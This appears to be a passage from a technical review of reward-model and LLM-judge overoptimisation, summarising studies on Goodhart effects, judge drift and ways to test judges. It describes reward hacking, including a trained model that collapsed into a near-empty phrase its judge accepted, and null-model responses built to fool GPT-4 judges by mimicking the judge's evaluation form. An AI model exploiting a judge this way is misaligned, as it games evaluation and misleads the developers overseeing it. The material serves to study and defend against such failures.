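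The same distinction between tails applies when a developer keeps everything above a score cutoff, which is closer to best-of-K. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to its starting level as the cutoff rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which quality has the heavier tail and selection remains useful.

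### How far bounded scores help

A judge that gives 0 to 5 points can't have heavy-tailed scores, so the result about reaching unlimited scores with almost no KL divergence doesn't apply. The coverage problem still applies, because the worst-case table above requires only a ranking.

Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, a score range of R lets an output become up to exp(R/β) times as probable. Suppose the judge wrongly gives 5 points to 0.1% of outputs and gives everything else 0. The misrated outputs then grow to 13% of the total with β = 1 and to 96% with β = 0.5.

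Limiting the scores can also introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose developer clips its rewards, which removes any incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Limiting scores to a large range may not help much, since they can still be heavy-tailed over the whole range that training reaches.

Some recent theory changes the penalty instead. Huang and colleagues analyse a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL divergence when a few outputs become much more probable. An output's probability can then increase by a factor of at most roughly R/β, instead of exp(R/β). The two values of β aren't directly comparable, but a linear limit leaves much less room for rare errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for another measure, Rényi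 divergence. Limiting Rényi divergence to any fixed budget prevents unlimited score inflation for a broad class of tails, including some for which limiting KL divergence does not.

For reward models without score limits, it matters whether the tails are heavy. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat and found that scores from Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, looked approximately normal. They then searched directly for high-scoring text. If 1% of outputs were the best text they found, the average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. Neither test rules out a rarer flaw, and seven rounds of best-of-4 amount to choosing the best of 16,384 answers to each instruction, about as many as in the whole sample.

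### What happened when researchers measured it

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement in 2022. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold-standard judge and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each small judge, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold-standard score.

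With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gain in gold-standard score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the judge and the method, and β is not the strength of a KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the curve's form from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, so the evidence for it extends beyond the data it was chosen to fit.

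Under exact retraining with a fixed judge, the best-of-n curve also predicts quality over several curation rounds. If quality peaks after three rounds of best-of-4, 87% of the peak gain remains after five rounds, and quality returns to its starting level at about round ten. Quality declines far more gradually here than in the worst-case table. One reason may be that the curves average over many prompts, which can hide abrupt failures on a few.

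Static accuracy had some predictive value in these experiments. Judges with similar validation loss tended to give similar gold-standard scores at n = 1,000, whether their quality came from size or from more data, though Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak. Larger judges also had a smaller β in both formulas, so quality declined less as optimisation continued. But all the judges had the same architecture and learned from the same gold standard, so it's unclear whether validation loss could rank judges of different kinds.

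A KL limit doesn't carry over from one training method to another. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar rise in the judge's score, and reached a higher peak in gold-standard quality. A sensible limit for best-of-n could stop reinforcement learning far too early.

### Which kinds of Goodhart effect the curves show

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the steeper slope of the judge's own score to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the β term, and therefore the eventual decline, mostly to extremal Goodhart. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart here, and they think their models were too weak to show adversarial Goodhart.

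This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate the mechanisms to test it. In an online discussion of the work, Gao and colleagues replied that one part of regressional Goodhart separates cleanly but conceded that the rest is "a bit blurry". Kwa and colleagues favour dependence between error and quality as the explanation for the decline, but allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

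The exact shape of the curves is less certain than the fact that they rise and then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimisation, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the trusted standard. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well.

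*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) disputes the common rule that the best possible gain grows with the square root of KL divergence. It derives an exact formula, in which the gain is the penalty strength times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The paper's word "disproves" is too strong for Gaussian scores, because the formula reduces to the square-root rule in that case. A developer can use the formula to estimate the gain from the first model's outputs before training. With an AI judge, this estimate predicts the judge's score rather than true quality, because the judge's score is what the model optimises.

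In the model of Aouad and colleagues, quality improves slowly with more calibration data because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others. At best, a developer can pick the highest-quality response among those relevant to the prompt, and the expected maximum of m Gaussian draws grows only as the square root of log m. If every response were relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the highest achievable quality by about 37%. If only 1% were relevant, it would start lower and rise by about 84%.

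In their experiments, growth was similarly slow when simulated noise flipped about a third of the preference labels. For the smallest judge, the square root of log M fitted hardly better than log M, so the exact formula remains uncertain. The theory also leaves out the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. It assumes an ideal judge that gives unseen responses an average score, but a real judge may give some of them very high scores.

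## Checking the judge on outputs from newer models and inside the training loop

Static accuracy doesn't measure how well a judge evaluates answers from later, stronger models, or how good a model becomes after training on the judge's choices. Developers can measure both directly, and in training runs, judges with lower static accuracy have sometimes produced better models than judges with higher static accuracy.

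### Accuracy on answers from newer models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from another. The older group has four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and the newer group has five with 7 to 70 billion, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. On a single attempt, the older models solve 17% to 26% of the problems in DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer models solve 42% to 50%. The two groups' release dates overlap by a month, so the split is between weaker and stronger models rather than strictly between older and newer ones.

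Each test item pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, both written by the same model. As in a curation round, the judge can't rely on stylistic differences between models. A judge gets credit only if it picks the correct answer in both presentation orders, so one that guesses at random each time scores 25%.

The researchers turned three open models into judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B), each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the judge to imitate explanations by GPT-4o that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to favour those explanations over ones that reached the wrong verdict, and the last method combined the two. The results on DeepScaleR, in percentage points, were:

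| Measure | Comparison | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | A judge trained on older answers: its accuracy on newer answers minus its accuracy on older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 |
| Refresh advantage | Accuracy on newer answers: judge trained on newer answers minus judge trained on older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 | +4.1 |
| Backward compatibility | Accuracy on older answers: judge trained on newer answers minus judge trained on older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 | −1.1 |
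| Question generalisation | Accuracy on new questions minus accuracy on new answers to questions from training | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.9 |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, apparently because the newer answers are harder to judge in general, not because of the judges' training data. Before any training as judges, the same three models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer answers. Their average fall was 3.5 points, almost the same as for the trained judges. The newer answers may be harder to judge because stronger models' mistakes are less obvious.

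The refresh advantage measures a judge's staleness better because it compares two judges on the same answers. Retraining the judge on newer answers helped in every setting, by at most 2 points with supervised fine-tuning and by 4 to 8 points with the other two methods. Ministral 8B gained the most, with the combined method, although the paper's text credits the largest gain to the 24-billion-parameter model.

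The judges trained on newer answers lost little accuracy on older ones, so a developer who replaces a stale judge can usually still use the new one to score earlier generations. Each test used 2,500 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1 point. The smallest differences in the table could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain the agreement across settings.

The results also depend on the subject. Singh and colleagues repeated the tests with two of the models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields that depend more on knowledge. Accuracy on newer answers fell by only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

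New questions reduced accuracy more than new models did. The largest judge lost the most, up to 10.2 points. A developer who tests a judge on questions from the judge's training data will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new questions, even if all the answers are new.

The newer models' answers differ from the older models' because other developers built better models, without training them against these judges or otherwise favouring a particular judge's mistakes. The test therefore measures only ordinary drift. A large fall in a judge's performance is a good reason not to start a training loop with it, but a small fall doesn't show that the judge will stay reliable when training selects for its errors.

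### What continual training gains

Retraining a judge from scratch for every new model is expensive. Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, in which a DPO judge that has already learned from older answers makes one further pass over newer ones. They conclude that this largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch, but their raw scores on newer answers show otherwise:

| Judge | Trained on older answers | After continual training | Retrained from scratch on newer answers |
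|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Continual training improved on the old judge by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points but stayed about 4 points below full retraining. The paper bases its conclusion on a chart that appears to plot these three gains. On that chart, a value near zero means the extra training achieved little, not that it caught up with full retraining.

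The comparison is somewhat unfair to continual training, which used about 1,000 training steps on newer answers, while the retrained judges used 2,800. It also used a setting that keeps the judge close to its starting point. A looser setting raised the Llama judge to 38.4% but left the other two less accurate than before the extra training. This evidence suggests that a developer should test a judge updated by continual training on the new answers before assuming that the update worked.

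### Training a model on the judge's choices

The more demanding check is to train a model with the judge and measure how good the model becomes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) did this for creative writing, which has no answer key.

Their gold-standard judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. In each pair, the story with more votes counted as the better one. On 1,000 held-out pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. The researchers then used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories and trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

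The smaller judges were of two kinds. Answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning to output just "A" or "B". Reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at each comparison and reinforces the ones that reach the right verdict. At every size, the reasoning judge had higher static accuracy than the answer-only judge. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 83.2% of held-out pairs, up from 60.0% before training.

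Each judge then trained a writing model through online DPO. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of preferences, while the online version collects new ones as the model changes. At each step, the current model writes two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compares them in both orders, and the training program drops pairs on which the two verdicts cancel out. For every remaining pair, the program reduces the loss

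−log σ(β · [m(winner) − m(loser)]),

where σ is the logistic function and m(y) is the logarithm of how much more probable story y has become than under a frozen reference model. The loss falls when the winner gains probability relative to the loser. Each step is thus like a small curation round with K = 2, except that the model also learns from the rejected story.

The researchers ran each writing model for about 460 steps, or some 88,000 prompts. Every ten steps they saved a batch of its stories, and the gold-standard judge compared the batches. From these verdicts they calculated Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The peak ratings compare as follows:

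| Writing model | Judge | Lead of answer-only over reasoning judge, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the answer-only judge produced the higher-rated model in seven of eight settings, although that judge was always the less accurate of the two on the test set. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero.

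Models trained by reasoning judges also lost more quality after their peak, falling by an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for models trained by answer-only judges. Overoptimisation occurred even with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had been right on more than 80% of the test pairs. In a separate set of ratings, this judge rated its model higher at step 460 than at step 320, while the gold-standard rating fell from 803 to 501.

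Among answer-only judges, size predicted the quality of the trained model more reliably than accuracy did. Training with the 14-billion-parameter judge produced a better 4-billion-parameter model than training with any smaller one. Size was less predictive among reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

Raychev and colleagues also compared judges that differed only in how long they had trained. They saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points, from 59.7% accuracy at the start to 82.3% after 300 steps, and trained a writing model with each version. Training with the judge saved at step 250, which had 79.2% accuracy, produced a better writing model than training with the final judge. This comparison avoids the difference in format, but it's a single case.

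### How far to trust the reversal

The gold-standard judge is itself a learned model, and its 79% agreement with Reddit votes was measured on human-written stories. Nobody knows how well it rates the stories that a trained model writes late in the process. Like the winning side, it is an answer-only Qwen3 model. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of their original models when rating unfamiliar stories. If so, shared preferences could explain part of the winning side's apparent advantage.

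To check this, they had a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare the best-rated outputs from both kinds of training. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. It preferred that side in 17 of 40 comparisons with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. The researchers call the audit inconclusive.

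It may be slightly worse for the main result than that. Taken at face value, the Elo leads in these two settings imply that the answer-only side should win about 75% of comparisons, well outside the audit's interval. The lower ends of the ratings' intervals imply about 62%, so it is still just possible that the two judges agree.

The answer-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse to train on. Each setting had only one run per judge, all the models came from the Qwen3 family, and the task was always creative writing. Peak ratings are noisy because a single lucky snapshot can set them, but averaging each run's five best snapshots gave the same seven-of-eight pattern, with a mean lead of 107 points.

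High ratings also hid repetition across stories. When the writing model and the judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the outputs from the answer-only run's peak shared the same opening line. A judge that compares only two stories at a time has no basis for penalizing a good opening that many other stories share.

These limits weaken the claim that answer-only judges are better. They have much less effect on the narrower finding that a lead of a few points in static accuracy is a poor reason to prefer one judge to another. That finding matters more to someone running a training loop.

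### Why accuracy and training value can diverge

Two judges with the same error rate can push a model in different directions. Suppose each misjudges 200 of 1,000 pairs, which gives both a static accuracy of 80%. One judge's errors have no pattern, so they mostly cancel out and slow the training down. The other's errors all favour stories with a twist ending, so together they push the model towards twist endings.

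Raychev and colleagues give the corresponding algebra for DPO. Reversing a label changes the update by β times the gradient of the difference m(winner) − m(loser), so an error matters more on some pairs than others. The judge also affects which pairs enter training, because the training program drops pairs on which the judge's verdicts cancel out. The researchers didn't record enough detail to tell how much either effect contributed to their results.

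Some of the judge's errors may help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that score above the model's current average. They prove that training can stall for a long time around mediocre outputs that the model already writes often. A judge that wrongly gives these outputs a low score can speed up improvement. An error usually makes little difference if the output scores below average with or without it.

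Shang and colleagues also built versions of ranking accuracy that account for the harm of each error. These usually predicted the quality of the trained model better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. Their proofs cover a simplified model that answers a single prompt.

The training method also affects how dangerous a rare error is. Under policy gradient, in the simplest case of this theory, where outputs share no features, an output's influence on its own growth is proportional to its current probability, so a rare overrated output hardly grows at first. Best-of-4 selection with exact retraining can instead nearly quadruple that output's share every round. The protection under policy gradient also weakens as training gets longer, because the proof requires the output's initial share to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training length. A judge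 that worked well with one training method therefore needs a new check before a developer uses it with another.

### Building a check from each generation's outputs

After each curation round, the developer can sample answers from the new generation and have trusted raters label them before starting the next round. The instructions should be new to both the judge and the model, since the results on question generalisation show how much better a judge can look on familiar ones. For each instruction, the developer draws as many answers as in training and asks the raters to compare pairs of them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

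Part of the labelling budget should go to random pairs, which give an unbiased estimate of agreement. The rest is better used on the answers that the judge scored highest. The developer should report the results for the two parts separately, because a pooled figure would not describe either part.

Agreement on random pairs can fall even if the judge hasn't got worse. As a model's answers become more alike, anyone will find it harder to tell which is better, as the untrained judges in the study by Singh and colleagues did with newer answers. Having a second trusted rater judge the same pairs provides a control. If the judge's agreement with the first rater falls from 80% to 72% and the second rater's falls from 82% to 75%, harder pairs explain most of the change. If the second rater's stays at 82%, the judge is more likely to be the problem.

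The number of labels needed depends on how small a fall in agreement the developer wants to detect. About 300 random pairs from each generation give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, the developer needs about 1,100 pairs per generation.

The raters should also judge whether the new generation is better than the last one by comparing one answer from each to the same instruction. Eighty comparisons, as in the audit of creative writing, leave an uncertainty of about 11 percentage points either way, while 300 reduce it to about 6. It also helps to read a batch of outputs together and count how many share an opening line, because comparisons of single answers won't reveal this repetition.

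Where an answer key exists, trusted labels take almost no effort to get, so developers can check the judge on every sample. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared the judge's reward with the answer key on all 25,600 samples in each training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the judge was slightly too strict and the model didn't learn to inflate its scores. However, an average can hide a rare flaw, and 100 steps is a short run. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so those groups had no pair of right and wrong answers for testing the judge's ranking. Developers should therefore sample more instructions than the number of labelled pairs would suggest.

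If the judge changes between rounds, a difference in scores no longer shows whether the outputs improved. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score a fixed pool of machine learning proposals. The results didn't support the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. With Mistral Small, 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% differed between versions, but 93% of the scores had the same value, so tie-breaking may account for much of that difference. Zhang and Yang recommend auditing a new version with about 200 calls on fixed examples before using it to score anything important. Human raters can also score these examples in every round to show whether their standards have shifted.

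A developer choosing between several judges can also run a short trial with each and compare the resulting models using trusted labels. The trial should include earlier checkpoints of a judge as well as the most accurate one, and measure quality at several points, because a judge that looks best early on may not stay best. It should also use a model of the intended size. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked around step 130 and then declined, while models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best at the end of training, so a trial on a small model could have missed the decline.

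## Testing the judge with constant and irrelevant responses

Checking a judge on each new generation's answers requires trusted labels. A developer can also test the judge without labels by giving it a response that ignores the instruction. Such a response is almost worthless, so a high score must be the judge's error. When the judge and a human rater disagree about an ordinary answer, the mistake could just as well be the human's.

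The test also uses inputs well outside the distribution the judge was calibrated on. Validation sets consist of real attempts to answer, so a developer can learn very little from static accuracy about how the judge scores blank or irrelevant text.

Such responses are usually worthless, but a constant "yes" is right for many yes-or-no questions, and a polite refusal is the best response to some requests. The test response should therefore contain nothing that could count as an answer.

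### A null model at the top of the leaderboards

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind MT-Bench, ran this test on a GPT-4 judge from November 2023. They submitted null models to three benchmarks, simulating a cheater who can query the judge but has never seen the benchmark's instructions. They assumed, but did not measure, that human raters would never prefer a null response, which is hard to dispute.

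The first responses tested contained self-praise or instructions to pick them, and they won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. Nonsense strings optimised against the judge also failed when used alone. Unfamiliar text was therefore not enough to make this judge's scores wrong, so a judge's scores can stay accurate outside the distribution it was calibrated on.

The successful responses imitated the layout of the judge's evaluation form, and this confused the judge about which text to assess. Zheng and colleagues wrote one version by hand and improved it with an automated search, using at most ten public instructions for each benchmark.

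| Benchmark | Best verified model, October 2024 | Null model, written by hand | Null model, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The handwritten response exploited a flaw specific to the GPT-4 judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, it had a length-controlled win rate of only 0.4%, although the two judges agreed with human raters about equally often (69.2% for GPT-4 and 68.8% for Llama). But a new search against the Llama judge raised the win rate to 95.1%, and searches against three other open models also produced win rates above 95%. All these judges had a serious flaw that their accuracy on ordinary answers did not reveal.

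The search made the response more effective against GPT-4 but reduced its win rate against GPT-3.5 to 0.4%, compared with 13.5% for the handwritten version. This is a reason to have a different judge also score the winning outputs in a training loop, although it won't catch flaws that both judges share.

### Length control outside its range

AlpacaEval's length correction estimates how much being longer helps an answer and adjusts the win rate to what it would be if both answers were equally long. It works well on ordinary models.

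The length correction made the null model's result worse. Because the responses were short, the correction raised the win rate from 59.5% to 76.8% for the handwritten version and from 76.9% to 86.5% after the search. The judge wasn't marking the responses down for brevity, so there was no disadvantage to correct. This is an extremal failure in the correction itself, which applies a relation between length and verdicts to responses that don't follow it. A developer who adds a length correction to a judge should run these tests on both the raw and the corrected scores.

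### Defences against the null model

Zheng and colleagues tried several defences, most of them against the handwritten version:

- **Hiding the judge's prompt.** They searched for responses using only paraphrased versions of the prompt, with Llama-3 8B as the judge. The result still won 92.1% of length-controlled comparisons under the original prompt, against 95.4% for a search that used the original.
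- **Filtering improbable text.** A filter that rejected any text more surprising to a small language model than GPT-4's own answers had no effect. The win rate stayed at 76.8%.
- **Reminding the judge to put the first instruction first.** This lowered the win rate to 62.5%.
- **Randomly altering characters.** Inserting or swapping 20% of them reduced the win rate to almost zero. But swapping only 1.25% also reduced the win rate of GPT-4o's honest answers to almost zero, so a developer couldn't use this defence in practice.

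None of these would make the judge safe to train on.

### Near-empty responses

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that an AI judge accepted responses containing no answer. They discovered this after one of their own training runs collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. By the end, 94% of the model's responses to new questions consisted only of the same short phrase announcing a thought process. The judge accepted about 90% of the model's responses as correct.

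They then tested twelve judges on about 18,000 questions from five datasets, three of them in mathematics. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one of ten near-empty responses (a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase), and had to decide whether the response matched the reference. The prompt for general-purpose models told them to reject anything unclear or incomplete. Nine of the judges compare as follows, with static accuracy taken from a public test set, VerifyBench:

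| Judge | Static accuracy | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
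| Master-RM 32B | 95.2% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Judges with almost the same static accuracy accepted from 0.1% to 67% of near-empty responses. The two large open models accepted the phrase from the collapsed run 67% to 91% of the time, depending on the dataset. Zhao and colleagues write that punctuation alone could fool GPT-4o up to 35% of the time, but their detailed results show that a blank space produced this figure and that the most successful punctuation mark reached 24%.

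Adding one word to a stock phrase cut the rate at which GPT-4o accepted it from 40% to 8% on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. A judge that rejects one near-empty response may therefore accept a close variant, so a test needs several versions of each such response.

Larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting near-empty responses. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers hardly matched anyone else's. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with fairly low acceptance, and acceptance rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response.

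Tests with the question removed from the prompt support this explanation. For Qwen2.5 72B, removing it reduced the average acceptance rate from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. On NaturalReasoning, which has open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. A judge often needs to see an open-ended question to decide whether two differently worded answers agree, so removing the question is mainly useful for mathematics.

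Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably lower the overall rate. The rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5 7B.

### Retraining the judge to reject them

To fix the flaw, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong. They then trained two new judges, called Master-RM in the table, on these sentences and 160,000 ordinary training examples.

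The fairest comparison is with Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the 160,000 examples alone. Ordinary judge training had already cut the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the new examples cut it further to 0.1%. Agreement with human raters stayed about the same.

Nearly all the remaining error was on NaturalReasoning, where the smaller new judge accepted 2.9% of responses consisting of one punctuation mark. The larger one accepted up to 5.4% there, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it calls the repaired judges immune.

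Whether a 2.9% acceptance rate is a problem depends on how often the judge accepts the model's other answers. If it accepts 40% of them, training will favor those answers over the 2.9% response. But on questions so hard that the model almost never succeeds, training could still favor that response.

None of the ten test responses was in the training data, but most of the fragments were, like the training examples, openings without answers. The experiment therefore shows that the repair extends to unfamiliar openings and bare punctuation. It doesn't show that the repaired judges would resist a confident wrong answer or text that imitates their evaluation form.

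### Whether ordinary training reaches these outputs

One could object that the null-model result doesn't support conclusions about training, because Zheng and colleagues searched for text that fools the judge, which is adversarial Goodhart. The result shows that misrated outputs exist, but not that a model would ever write them.

The objection is strong for the null-model text. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the responses averaged about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a model had a one-in-ten chance of writing each successive token, the probability of the whole text would be 10⁻²⁰⁰, and best-of-4 selection with exact retraining would need at least 332 rounds to make it common. Looser variants might be more probable and still work, but simplified layouts did much worse, with win rates of 17% and 39%.

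Near-empty responses are far easier to reach. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often a model writes them before any training against a judge. They sampled 174,760 answers to mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and looked for 14 kinds of worthless response, including near-empty ones. They found 19 such responses, about one in 9,200. They then trained the model against vulnerable judges for 300 steps without raising that rate, and the model did not learn to exploit the judge in any of these runs.

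The researchers had to teach the model these responses before they could study exploitation, so they put each kind into 0.3% to 4% of its fine-tuning examples. Even then, the model learned to exploit the judge in only 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and in no runs on easy ones.

They predicted which flaw the model would exploit first from its exposure, which is

exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of responses of that kind before training, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of them that it accepts. The first kind to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. A test of the judge alone would therefore have named the wrong flaw half the time.

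In the main runs, no kind with an exposure below 1.92 accepted responses per step took hold within 300 steps. In three further runs, a kind with an exposure of 0.89 to 1.46 took over, but only after the model had begun to exploit another kind. With 256 responses per step, the untrained model's exposure would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted everything. That is about 70 times lower than the lowest exposure of any kind that a model exploited first, though exploitation might still occur in a longer run. The time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so if that pattern holds at such low exposures, exploitation would take more than 10,000 steps.

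The collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues describe is the counterexample, because nobody had taught that model to write empty openings. One likely reason it learned to write them is that many honest answers begin with such phrases, so it only had to learn to stop early. A model can much more easily learn to exploit a flaw that requires a small change to ordinary answers than one that requires an unusual layout.

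If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, an accepted near-empty response earns the same reward as a correct answer, and exact retraining preserves the proportions between outputs with equal scores. If a model answers a question correctly 16.6% of the time, as Lyu's model did on hard problems, and writes a near-empty response once in 9,200 attempts, near-empty responses level off at about 0.07% of its output. They can come to dominate only where the model never gets the answer right. Real training offers less protection, because learning one phrase that works for every question may be easier than learning to solve them all.

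Even in a single round of best-of-4, a near-empty response is more likely to win on harder problems. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one near-empty candidate, judges the other three correctly, and breaks ties at random. The near-empty response wins about 78% of the time on the hard problems, but only 33% on the easy ones, where the model is right 76% of the time. Developers therefore need to test a judge more strictly before using it on questions that are difficult for the model.

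### A test battery

Several tests can be combined, each aimed at a different weakness:

| Response to give the judge | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A blank, a punctuation mark or a stock opening, in every language the model uses | Scoring the question or reference answer instead of the response |
| A constant paragraph that praises itself | Treating a response's claims about itself as evidence |
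| Constant text laid out like part of the judge's prompt | Confusing the response with the evaluation form |
| A good answer to a different instruction | Rewarding fluency without checking relevance |
| A correct answer after the numbers in the question have changed | Rewarding a consistent solution to the wrong problem |
| The most common phrase in the newest generation, sent in reply to unrelated instructions | Overrating something the model already writes |

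The swapped answers are useful because they are fluent and otherwise normal, so they resemble a trained model's outputs more than a punctuation mark does. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested reward models for mathematics with both swapped answers and altered numbers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored responses under wrong instructions, a generic instruction and paraphrases of the right one. The paraphrases are a good control because a judge that uses the instruction should lower its score when the instruction is wrong, but hardly change it for a paraphrase.

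The developer should run the tests with the exact prompt and settings planned for training. Qwen2.5 7B accepted one stock phrase on 86% of problems in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, but on only 4% to 24%, depending on the dataset, in those by Zhao and colleagues. The problems differed, and the prompts probably did too. Published results are therefore a poor substitute for these tests, which the developer should repeat whenever the judge or its prompt changes.

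The tests need no labels, so a developer can use many instructions. If a judge rejects a response on all 300 randomly chosen instructions, the response's acceptance rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 instructions, again with no acceptances.

For a judge that gives scores, the useful measure is the test response's rank among the model's own answers to the same instruction. Best-of-4 selection makes the response more common in the first round only if it outranks about 63% of those answers. If a worthless response beats half of them, the judge has made an alarming error, but selection would still make that response rarer. For a pairwise judge, the developer should compare the test response with the model's own answers, in both orders, rather than only with a strong baseline, because a response that loses to the baseline may still beat a weak candidate.

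Some developers pool the answers to many instructions and keep the highest-scored ones. They need to rank the test response within the whole pool, because a judge that ranks answers to the same instruction well may not give comparable scores across instructions. In one experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the reward model that was best at ranking answers to the same instruction chose a worse set from the pool than a slightly less accurate model did.

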